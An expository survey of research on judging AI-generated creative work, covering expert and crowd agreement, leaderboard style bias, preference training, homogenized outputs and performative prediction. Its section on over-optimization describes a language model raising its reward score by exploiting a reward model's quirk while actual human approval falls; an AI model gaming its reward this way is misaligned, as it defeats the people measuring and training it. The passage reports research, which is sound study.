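A developer who wants a score for a picture or a short story can get one from the public, from professionals or from a judge model. Professionals agree with one another more than members of the public do. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists measurements of agreement for many creative tasks. Crowd ratings of 10,000 humorous texts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, while seven joke writers who rated 80 texts reached 0.40. But people can agree because they notice the same real fault or because they had the same teachers.

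### What designers agree about

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) treat disagreement among professionals as information. They recruited 28 evaluators from 13 countries through Contra, a network of freelance creative workers, to judge AI output in five fields: website landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The prompts covered three phases of a job. A designer looks for a direction in ideation, develops it in mockup, and asks for small corrections in refinement.

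For each prompt, the evaluators saw unlabeled outputs from four models, chose between every pair and explained their choices. They also rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. This produced about 15,000 judgments, including the written comments.

Hopkins and colleagues examine how far the evaluators agree on each of the three scales. They agreed most about whether an output followed the prompt and whether it had technical faults such as illegible text. They agreed less about visual appeal, where aesthetic direction and willingness to take risks matter. One reviewer compared an advertising image to luxury fashion photography, and another thought it looked cheap. The researchers conclude that developers should train models to follow the prompt and avoid technical faults every time, and let users steer visual appeal.

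Evaluators' agreement also changed between phases. Kendall's W measures how similar several people's rankings are, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For advertising images, it rose from 0.35 in ideation to 0.55 in refinement, as comments turned to checkable matters like typography. For landing pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the refinement phase, all four models made pages that worked, and evaluators said they were choosing by personal preference.

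Designers' tastes may differ, but low agreement isn't enough to show it. If two pages are almost equally good, people with identical tastes will choose between them more or less at random. Showing each designer the same pair again a few weeks later would help, since they should repeat a choice based on a real preference more often than a random one. The usability and visual appeal scales also overlap, with a correlation of 0.82 in refinement. The agreement figures are uncertain too, because each field had only about five evaluators.

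The benchmark does show that a single ranking can leave out useful information. In the ideation phase for brand images, evaluators ranked Google's Gemini 3 first 38% of the time and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 first 33% of the time. But GPT Image won 63% of its paired comparisons, while Gemini won 49%. A studio hoping for one outstanding draft might prefer Gemini, while one that wants to avoid bad drafts would probably do better with GPT Image.

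### The advantage of being average

Judge models are much cheaper than designers, and one result seems to support using them. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) used beauty ratings that 511 people had given to 347 photographs on a nine-point scale. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were leading models in mid-2025, the same questions. The average AI rating was closer to a given person's rating than another individual's rating was, but the average human rating was closer still.

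Almost any rating near the middle has this advantage, so the result doesn't show that AI understands your taste better than your neighbor does. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rate a photograph 2, 5 and 8. On average, two of them differ from each other by 4 points, but each differs from the group's average of 5 by only 2. A machine that answers 6 to everything, without looking at the photograph, differs from the three of them by 4, 1 and 2 points, or about 2.3 on average. As in the study, the machine comes closer than another person but not as close as the human average.

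The general reason is easiest to see with squared differences. Let $x$ and $y$ be the ratings of two people picked at random from a large group whose ratings have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $c$ be the machine's rating. Then

$$E(x-y)^2 = 2\sigma^2, \qquad E(x-c)^2 = \sigma^2 + (c-\mu)^2$$

The difference between two people's ratings includes individual variation twice, while the difference between a person's rating and a model's includes it only once, plus the model's own error. On this measure, a model does better than another person whenever its rating is within one standard deviation of the average. A model can meet that threshold with a large error, and the models' ratings in the study were 1.3 to 1.4 points too high.

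The models' average rating rose by about one point for each point that the human average rose, which is better evidence that they had learned something. They could tell which photographs people in general find beautiful. But a person's taste is largely how they differ from that average, as Ana did when she gave the photograph a 2. Abe and colleagues note that they didn't ask the models to predict particular people's ratings, so a model might still learn to do it.

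### Trained readers and general readers

In fiction, the choice of judges can reverse the result. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from MFA programs in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. In a second round, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of the author it had to imitate.

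The table shows how often each group thought the AI passage was better written.

| | AI given instructions and examples | AI trained on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% |

The left-hand figures are converted from the paper's odds ratios. For trained readers the ratio is 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as a roughly eightfold preference for human writing. But that ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. Trained readers actually preferred human writing by a little under three to one, or about 73%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives 82.7% for the experts' preference for human writing and 62% for their later preference for AI. Majority votes among three independent judges would turn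 the left-hand figures of 73% and 58% into about 83% and 62%, so the two sets of figures may differ only because the votes were counted differently.

The two groups gave different reasons. General readers praised passages for being clear and easy to follow, while trained readers wrote about narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. Trained readers also agreed with one another far more in the first round. Their agreement was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance.

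Trained readers may also have been reacting to signs of AI. A detection program recognized 97% of the AI passages in the first round but only 3% in the second, and in the first round the trained readers disliked the most recognizable passages most. Perhaps they disliked clichés, which AI overused, or guessed that a passage was by AI and marked it down for that. Clichés and similar features of style explained only about 16% of the effect, so it is still unclear which explanation is right.

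Older studies seem to show an even wider gap, but their groups read different stories. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) compared five collections of stories and ratings. Business students preferred the AI text 57.6% of the time, literature students 23%, and two panels of experts 13% and 2%. The business students compared a small model with average writers, while the experts compared GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron, or several models with stories from *The New Yorker*. The experts might have preferred the AI text more often if it had been compared with weaker writing. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues is more convincing because both groups judged the same kind of comparison.

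There is less evidence on experts in poetry. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) cites a study by Porter and Machery in which non-experts identified the source of human and GPT-3.5 poems 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In *Beauty Is Human*, participants judged AI poems to be human work 61% of the time, compared with 55% for poems by people. They also tended to rate the AI poems higher. Participants who wrote poetry were as inclined as the others to assume that a poem they liked was by a human.

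A judge model can match an existing ranking better than non-experts can. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) used 90 poems already sorted into good, medium and bad. Claude 3 Opus ranked them in small batches, and its quality rankings correlated with that sorting at up to 0.87. This shows that the model could apply the standard behind the sorting, but not that other readers should accept that standard.

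### Leaderboards and the look of an answer

Preference leaderboards collect the public's judgments on a much larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site ranks the models by these votes. Nobody checks whether voters read the answers to the end, so an answer's appearance may strongly influence their votes.

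Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. After controlling for which model wrote each answer, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in vocabulary variety went with 17% higher odds. When they adjusted the ranking for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. On the site's own leaderboard in July 2026, switching on a similar adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

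It isn't clear whether adjusting a ranking for style makes it better. Bold text may distract voters from a weak answer, or it may help them find what they asked for. The adjusted rankings didn't match tests of general capability any better than the raw one did. Even so, *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, now at Arena.ai, has shown style-adjusted scores by default since May 2025. Adjusting for style may be reasonable for questions about tax law, but it makes little sense for a poem, because varied vocabulary is part of what the reader is judging.

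The public's standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, between models that did not change during that period. For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The same voters grew harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier ones. But in 2024, when people picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often as before.

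Voters' answers to "which is better?" therefore stayed stable while their answers to "is either good enough?" did not. A Bradley–Terry score depends only on the first question, so a leaderboard can look perfectly steady while its voters become less and less satisfied. (These votes cover every kind of prompt, and standards for stories may move differently.)

### Asking what a work means

Some researchers think that scoring is the wrong way to evaluate cultural work. *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and starts from three difficulties. First, the meaning of a work depends on its context, so *Huckleberry Finn* means something different to a reader today than it did to its first American readers. Second, different communities can have different valid readings of the same work. Third, conflicting readings don't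 always need to be resolved, since removing all the ambiguity from a poem usually makes it worse.

They recommend that evaluators say whose perspective they are taking, test a system over several exchanges, include the people who use it, and study the setting as well as the output. For example, readers would learn very little about an AI-written eulogy for a woman from a score of 4 out of 5. An interpretive evaluator might ask her friends how it portrays her, and whether a joke about her temper sounds affectionate at her funeral.

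Kommers and Holtzman (2026), in *AI as Entertainment*, apply similar ideas to films, stories and chatbots made for fun. They call views and likes "thin" measures and suggest also considering a work's ambiguity, its friction (the resistance that makes it memorable) and what people think of it in retrospect. Researchers could easily try the last measure by asking the same viewers again a month later. These proposals are still sketches, as Kommers and Holtzman acknowledge.

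A developer choosing between two systems could object that a collection of interpretations is little help. Kommers and colleagues partly accept this, since they deny that any comprehensive set of tests could rank systems at producing culture. But the developer can still compare the systems within a fixed frame. The woman's friends can read eulogies by both and say which they would rather hear, though their preference doesn't show which system is better at eulogies in general, let alone at writing. Whoever picks the frames can influence which system wins, so a developer should have to name them before seeing the results.

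### Skill or a shared education

The case for experts is that they are trained and have compared many works, as Hume also wanted of his true judges. A general reader who sees one AI passage may enjoy a metaphor that an editor has already seen in fifty others. A test with short passages hides this repetition. The essay *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* adds that most people have little experience of any particular genre, which is why its author had trouble judging a sample of AI metafiction (fiction about fiction).

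The argument for letting the public judge is that experts may only reflect the tastes of their own circle. The 28 trained readers all lived in the United States, were between 25 and 35, and came mostly from a few well-known programs. They had also written the human passages, so although nobody judged their own work, they were comparing AI's writing with their peers'. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who found that American writing programs taught "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and later switched to "Find your voice". Experts from the same period might have agreed with one another but disagreed with experts from the other. Marco and colleagues likewise warn that the label "expert" can hide differences in training and taste.

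Self-interest may also bias experts' judgments, because many writers fear that AI will take their work. The second round of the fiction experiment is some evidence against such bias, since the trained readers ended up preferring AI passages to their peers'. But biased readers might have done the same if they couldn't recognize the AI passages, and many of the readers interviewed afterwards said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

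Researchers could learn more by having general readers read AI fiction for several months and then judge the original passages again. If the readers came to share the experts' complaints, the experts had probably noticed something that takes practice to see. If they didn't, the experts' standard would look more like one group's taste. A comparison group would need to read as much human fiction in a single style, because people can also turn against a style out of boredom.

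## What training on predicted approval does to the work

Even if an audience's taste never changed, training a model to make more of what people like would tend to change the work in ways nobody asked for. Raters lean toward text that is familiar and easy to grasp, the reward model learns to predict this preference, and optimization exaggerates those qualities in the work.

### Raters' preference for the typical

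Psychologists have long found that people prefer things that are familiar or easy to take in. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this preference in a set of AI answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers were to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability it got from a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and this held with two different base models.

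Some of this preference may be sound judgment, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and ordinary wording is often clearer. The answers weren't mainly jokes or stories, but the preference could matter more in comedy and fiction, where many possible outputs are about equally good and the choice between them has to depend on something else.

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an output $y$ as its real quality $u(y)$ plus a bonus for being typical, $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the base model produces it. If $\beta$ is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the base model, the model that does best in training produces $y$ with probability

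$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose the base model has three equally good jokes about a dentist and produces them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 3, and the trained model produces them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time, so the third joke becomes rare even though it is as good as the other two.

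A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because it would also predict the raters' preference for typical work more accurately. Reward models also make errors of their own. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and found that reward models' scores followed the average rating less closely among answers of similar quality. This is partly to be expected, since noise matters more when the real differences are small. But in training, an arbitrary difference between the scores of two equally good jokes can determine which one the model learns to tell.

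### When the score and the approval part ways

A reward model might slightly overrate any joke that ends by repeating its first line. This hardly matters early in training, because the language model can raise its score by writing better jokes. Once those gains run out, it can still raise its score by ending more jokes with their first lines. Predicted approval then keeps rising while people's actual approval levels off or falls, which is called over-optimization.

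Measuring this with people would be expensive because they would have to rate new outputs at every stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization (2022)* replaces them with a "gold" reward model, whose labels are used to train other reward models, the proxies. Optimizing a language model against a proxy raises the gold score at first and later lowers it. In these experiments, a penalty for drifting from the original model did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, so the penalty may have little benefit over stopping earlier.

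Developers can also train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* reports over-optimization there too, with GPT-4 judging the answers in place of people. Correcting for the length of answers didn't eliminate it.

How much optimization is worthwhile depends on how many choices the developer has collected. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of possible outputs follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain in real quality is at most

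$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons between outputs, $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ measures how far the trained model may move from the original. For example, picking the best of 100 jokes gives a $K$ of about 3.6. When $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the limit stops rising, and optimizing further risks making the work worse. The logarithm grows slowly, so even if every output is relevant ($p = 1$), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, curves of this general shape fitted the results closely.

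More data therefore reduces over-optimization, though with sharply diminishing returns. The raters' preference for typical work would remain even if the same raters made a million comparisons.

### The case that language models write kitsch

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that this kind of training produces kitsch, using criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. Kitsch depicts a subject that stirs stock emotions, such as love or nostalgia. The depiction is competent and conventional, so people recognize the subject at once, but it adds almost nothing to what they already associate with it. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet appeals to its owner because it is a reminder of Paris, so it is worth little to someone who has never been there.

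On their account, a language model first learns to predict the next word, which favors common phrasing and broad emotions over rare ones. Training on human preferences then favors whatever most raters like. The model also has no artistic intention of its own. They call kitsch an almost necessary consequence of this and say it is hard to imagine a training method that would avoid it.

To see whether readers notice, they took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition, chosen to range from less to more kitschy. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story of the same length from the premise alone. In a pilot study, 60 people recruited online said which story in each pair was kitschier, without knowing that one was by AI. They chose the AI story 50.7% of the time, which suggests no difference, but the definitions of "kitsch" they had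 written down varied widely.

In the main study, each of the 101 participants picked one of four definitions of kitsch, then used it to judge which story was kitschier in each of five pairs. They also said which story they had enjoyed more. The last two columns give the estimated chance that a participant enjoyed the AI story more, depending on which story they had called kitschier.

| Meaning of "kitsch" | Participants | Called AI story kitschier | Enjoyed AI more, if AI kitschier | Enjoyed AI more, if human kitschier |
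|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |
| Quirky, for a niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |

The first two definitions match Kulka's criteria, and people who used them mostly found the AI stories kitschier. Those who took "kitsch" to mean bad art usually applied it to the prizewinning human story. All four groups enjoyed the AI stories more, giving them 67% of the votes for enjoyment overall. Among people who defined kitsch as being easy to take in, those who called the AI story kitschier were more likely to enjoy it. If a developer had asked these readers only which story they enjoyed and trained a model on the answers, the model would probably have learned to write more kitsch.

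### Whether the training makes kitsch inevitable

The experiment can't show that training caused the kitsch. All ten AI stories came from one 2024 model, and there was no base model to compare it with. The premises may also have pushed the stories toward sentiment. One of the human stories follows a father who drinks alone on a park bench and once stood drunk in a playground, screaming his child's name. GPT-4o's premise begins "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", and the story it wrote has a man slumped in an armchair with a whiskey bottle in one hand and a small stuffed lion in the other. A human writer given only the premise might have used a similar detail, so stories that people wrote from the same premises would have made a fairer comparison.

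The argument from missing intention has a different problem, which is that it doesn't depend on how a model was trained. If work without an artistic intention is always kitsch, then everything a language model writes by itself is kitsch, whatever readers notice in it. The claim about training therefore has to rest on convention and mass appeal.

Learning to predict the next word favors what is conventional given the preceding text, so after a strange opening, a strange continuation may be the likely one. Whether a reward model favors mass appeal depends on whose choices it learns from, and a developer could collect choices from poets. In the fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained readers came to prefer AI passages to human ones once GPT-4o had been trained on the works of the author it was imitating. Klinge and colleagues could fairly reply that kitsch also borrows its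 style and leaves the inventing to other artists, but they would still be conceding that different training can produce work that demanding readers prefer. Kitsch looks more like the default result of training on broad approval than a necessary one.

### The same answers from different models

Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, to look for the kind of repetition seen in ChatGPT's early jokes, both within and across models. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 meaning identical. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most of the models' metaphors for time, for example, compared it to a river. The researchers named this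 effect the Artificial Hivemind, and their paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (Allen School, University of Washington, 2026).

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers would be. Jiang and colleagues gave only the figure for answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, and their paper now describes this as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request,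 but some of it is real repetition.

Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted the time metaphors by what they compared time to. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, rivers and weavers. Across 43 of the original models, rivers appeared in 90% of answers and weaving in 3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. People have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just be reflecting human habit. Nobody has a matched set of human answers to check this against. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small one by crowdsourcing, but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

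In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for single words. Most models answered each of the 96 prompts eight times. Ninety-five prompts each named a category, such as trees or tools, and one said only "Pick a word." For that one, 46% of the answers were "serendipity." For 28 of the prompts, at least 80% of the answers were the same word, including "oak" for trees and "hammer" for tools, at 95% each. When models didn't give the most common answer, they mostly gave the same second choice. For condiments, 91% of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard."

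Parikh could compare 20 of the categories with surveys of people. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average but only 36% of people's first answers, and the models were more concentrated in 18 categories. One exception was countries, where 66% of the people surveyed named their own. The comparison is imperfect because these people were American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. Still, the gap is large, and it is better evidence of unusual sameness than the river metaphors are. It can't show whether the models' plots or punchlines are equally alike.

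### Where the sameness starts

Studies of open models find that most of the shift toward common answers happens before training on predicted approval. Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The base model gave the most common answer across the 105 models 23% of the time. Instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised this to 54%. Training on preferences then raised it only to 58%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning left it at 57%. The base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 tries. After instruction tuning, that word was the model's top choice, at 14%, and the later stages reduced it to 2%.

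These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the first step, because base models often fail to answer the question at all. The final stage also rewarded answers that a program could check, so the test provides little evidence about long optimization against a reward model. Developers often use existing models to write the example answers, which may pass the effects of an older model's preference training on to the new one.

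Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the sameness further back, to the base model, in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They trained a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the topics they would test. When asked about time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the model still used one comparison most often for each. Adding one example that used that comparison raised its share to between 48% and 92% of answers. Adding one odd example, such as comparing time to a sandwich, had almost no effect.

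They conclude that instruction tuning can amplify sameness but not introduce it. Their results don't quite support this, since five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor for time were enough to teach it. But they also found that base models converge without further training. With a plain prompt, Llama's comparisons for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's answer might, 87% were rivers. Two other base models mostly compared time to a thief. A base model can apparently produce both varied and conventional text, and the role of a helpful assistant brings out the conventional kind. These experiments covered only five topics and small models, though.

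This fits Zhang and colleagues' formula, in which a preference for the typical strengthens the base model's existing tendencies. Developers could still do better. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist over successive releases, while some recent Claude models became less so. DeepSeek v3.2 gave much more varied answers than an earlier release built from the same base model, so the difference must come from later training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs (2026)* reports that some models give more varied answers than the data they should match, and that further training can bring both these models and those that vary too little closer to the data.

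### Getting the variety back

The simplest method is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more common, but this often isn't enough. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe (2026)* reports that models choosing among options that should have been equally likely gave the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases the odds between options were more than a million to one, a gap of over 14 on a logarithmic scale. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves that gap but still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one. Higher temperatures also tend to make longer text incoherent.

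Models can describe a range of answers better than they can sample from it, so Zhang and colleagues ask them to describe it. They replace a prompt like "Tell a joke about coffee" with "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Quality suffers if the prompt asks for too many answers at once.

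Other changes to a prompt's wording add less variety than they seem to. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, which more than tripled one measure of variety based on embeddings. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. In an earlier version of Parikh's census, 44 models had to name an unusual fruit, and 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

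How much quality drops as variety increases depends on how researchers measure both. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that specify what kind of variety a task needs, such as a different plot or tone for a story. When they measured variety by vocabulary and quality by a reward model's scores, more variety came with a large drop in quality. The drop was small when they had judge models count only differences that matter for the task and grade quality against a checklist for each prompt.

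Neither a reward model nor a checklist is enough to determine how much quality is lost when outputs become more varied. A reward model that has learned to prefer typical text will give an unusual story a lower score because it is unusual. A checklist may not, but a joke can meet every requirement on a list without being funny. Human readers would have to rate the varied outputs to measure the loss, and their preference for the familiar would affect those ratings too.

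### When sameness is a fault

For some tasks, people want sameness. Jain and colleagues sort tasks into eight types by the kind of variety that is useful. Every answer to "How many divisors does 196 have?" should give the same number, though the methods may differ. Accounts of why Isaac Newton is famous can emphasize different facts but shouldn't invent any. Riddles can differ in almost everything. When the researchers used general prompts for variety on questions with one correct answer, the models gave an average of two different answers in five tries, so at least one was wrong. Prompts suited to the task avoided this in the three commercial models the researchers tested.

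A joke or a story can be conventional and still be what one person wanted. Someone who asks for one joke about a dentist loses nothing if a million other people get the same one. The sameness becomes a problem when that person asks for another joke, tells the first one to a friend who has already heard it, or tries another company's model for something new. It is also a problem for the third of the audience that would have loved an odder joke but is never offered one.

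Standard preference training misses most of this, because raters compare two outputs at a time and the reward model scores each output separately. The dentist joke gets the same predicted approval the hundredth time as the first. A developer could catch the problem by having people rate twenty jokes from the same model in a row, or reduce it by rewarding a batch for variety as well as quality.

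## When a prediction changes what it predicts

An audience that hears a hundred similar dentist jokes may change too, growing fond of the style or sick of it. Either way, its next ratings will partly reflect the jokes the system has already told. A reward model trained on those ratings predicts the responses of an audience that earlier predictions helped to shape.

### Whether a public forecast can come true

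In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his reasoning that if a forecast has enough authority and reach, people act on it, and their actions change the outcome. Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, as when a video site predicts that visitors will like a clip, displays it prominently, and so gets it more views. Others are self-negating, as when an app predicts light traffic on a road and drivers fill it.

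Herbert Simon replied to this kind of doubt in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. They argued that a forecast can take its own effect into account. Suppose a fashion magazine forecasts what share of its readers will wear yellow this summer. If it forecast 0%, 30% would wear yellow, and each ten points added to the forecast would lower that share by two points. A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because only 24% would then wear yellow, but a forecast of 25% would come true.

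Such a forecast exists whenever the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. At a forecast of 0%, the outcome can't be below the forecast, and at 100% it can't be above it. The two must therefore be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%.

The magazine can't use this argument to find the right number, and there may be more than one. If readers like to follow a crowd, a forecast of either 10% or 60% might come true, whichever one the magazine published. The magazine would then be choosing what people wear, much as false download counts made some songs in Music Lab popular.

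### A model that shapes its own data

In 2020 a team that included Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and Juan Perdomo brought the problem into machine learning under the name "performative prediction". Developers usually assume that a model's data come from a fixed source. In performative prediction, the data depend on which model is in use. If $\theta$ stands for the model's settings, $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that people produce once the developer deploys it. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on one piece of data, $z$. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

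$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{S} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{S})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A developer can test a model for stability by retraining on the latest data and checking whether another model would fit the audience better as it is now. Optimality is harder to confirm, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, because it requires comparing each model on the audience that model would create. The developer would have to know how people would react to models that nobody has deployed.

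### Retraining on a moving taste

Suppose a comedy app places jokes on a scale of absurdity, where 0 is a typical sitcom joke and jokes with negative scores are more down-to-earth. The app predicts that its users like level $\theta$ best and supplies jokes at that level. The users' average taste then becomes $1 + e\theta$, where $e$ is the app's influence. At each retraining, the developer sets $\theta$ to the last average observed, since that gives the smallest squared error.

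| Value of $\theta$ | Start | 1st retraining | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users drift toward the supply ($e = 0.5$) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Users flee the supply ($e = -1.5$) | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.625 |

In the first case, the gap between $\theta$ and 2 halves each time. At 2, the app predicts its average user's taste exactly, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would find nothing to fix. But the app has moved average taste from 1 to 2.

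In the second case, 0.4 is a consistent prediction, since $1 - 1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. Retraining never reaches it, because each new value lands on the other side of 0.4 and 1.5 times as far away as the last. The developer might conclude that the users are fickle, although they react to a given level of absurdity in the same way every time.

The 2020 team proved a general condition under which retraining settles. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the data can move when the model changes by one unit. Let $\gamma$ measure how sharply the loss curves as the model changes, and $\beta$ how strongly a change in the data alters the direction training pushes the model. If the loss is well behaved and $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For squared error, $\gamma$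 and $\beta$ are equal, so the comedy app settles if $e$ is between −1 and 1. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), retraining can diverge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails.

Even when predictions strongly influence users' tastes, a developer who expects this can still find a stable prediction. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the same kind of equation and adds a penalty for large predictions. If the penalty halved every prediction, the predictions of the app whose users move away from them would go from 0 to 0.5, 0.125 and 0.41, and settle near 0.29. That is too low, since users' average taste would then be 0.57, but the developer could correct for the penalty and recover 0.4.

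Two ordinary retrainings would also be enough to calculate the influence. The app's first change was +1 and its second was −1.5, and dividing the second by the first gives an influence of −1.5. The developer can then calculate the consistent point and go straight to it. This works only if nothing else changes between retrainings. Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates the influence if underlying tastes drift, as tastes in jokes and clothes surely do.

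His equations also allow the influence to vary from one work to another, which can distort a ranking. Suppose the app now predicts how much people will enjoy each kind of joke. If $s$ is how much they would enjoy it without the prediction's influence, $e$, the stable prediction is $s/(1-e)$, the same formula as for the bandwagon effect. Slapstick, with an $s$ of 1 and an $e$ of 0.5, has a stable prediction of 2. Wordplay, with an $s$ of 1.5 and an $e$ of 0.2, has one of about 1.9. Slapstick ranks first and both predictions are correct, but people would have enjoyed wordplay more without the app's influence.

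### When a wrong prediction does better

So far, the app could change only its users' average taste. Suppose that they also become more alike as the jokes get more absurd, so that the variance of their tastes is $1 - 0.2\theta$. With $e = 0.5$, the average squared error is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = (1 + 0.5\theta - \theta)^2 + (1 - 0.2\theta)$$

The first term is the error about the average user, and the second comes from the differences between users. At the stable point, 2, the first term is zero and the loss is 0.60. When the app predicts 2.4, the average taste is only 2.2, so the first term is no longer zero. The loss is still lower, at 0.56, because users' tastes are more alike and therefore easier to predict.

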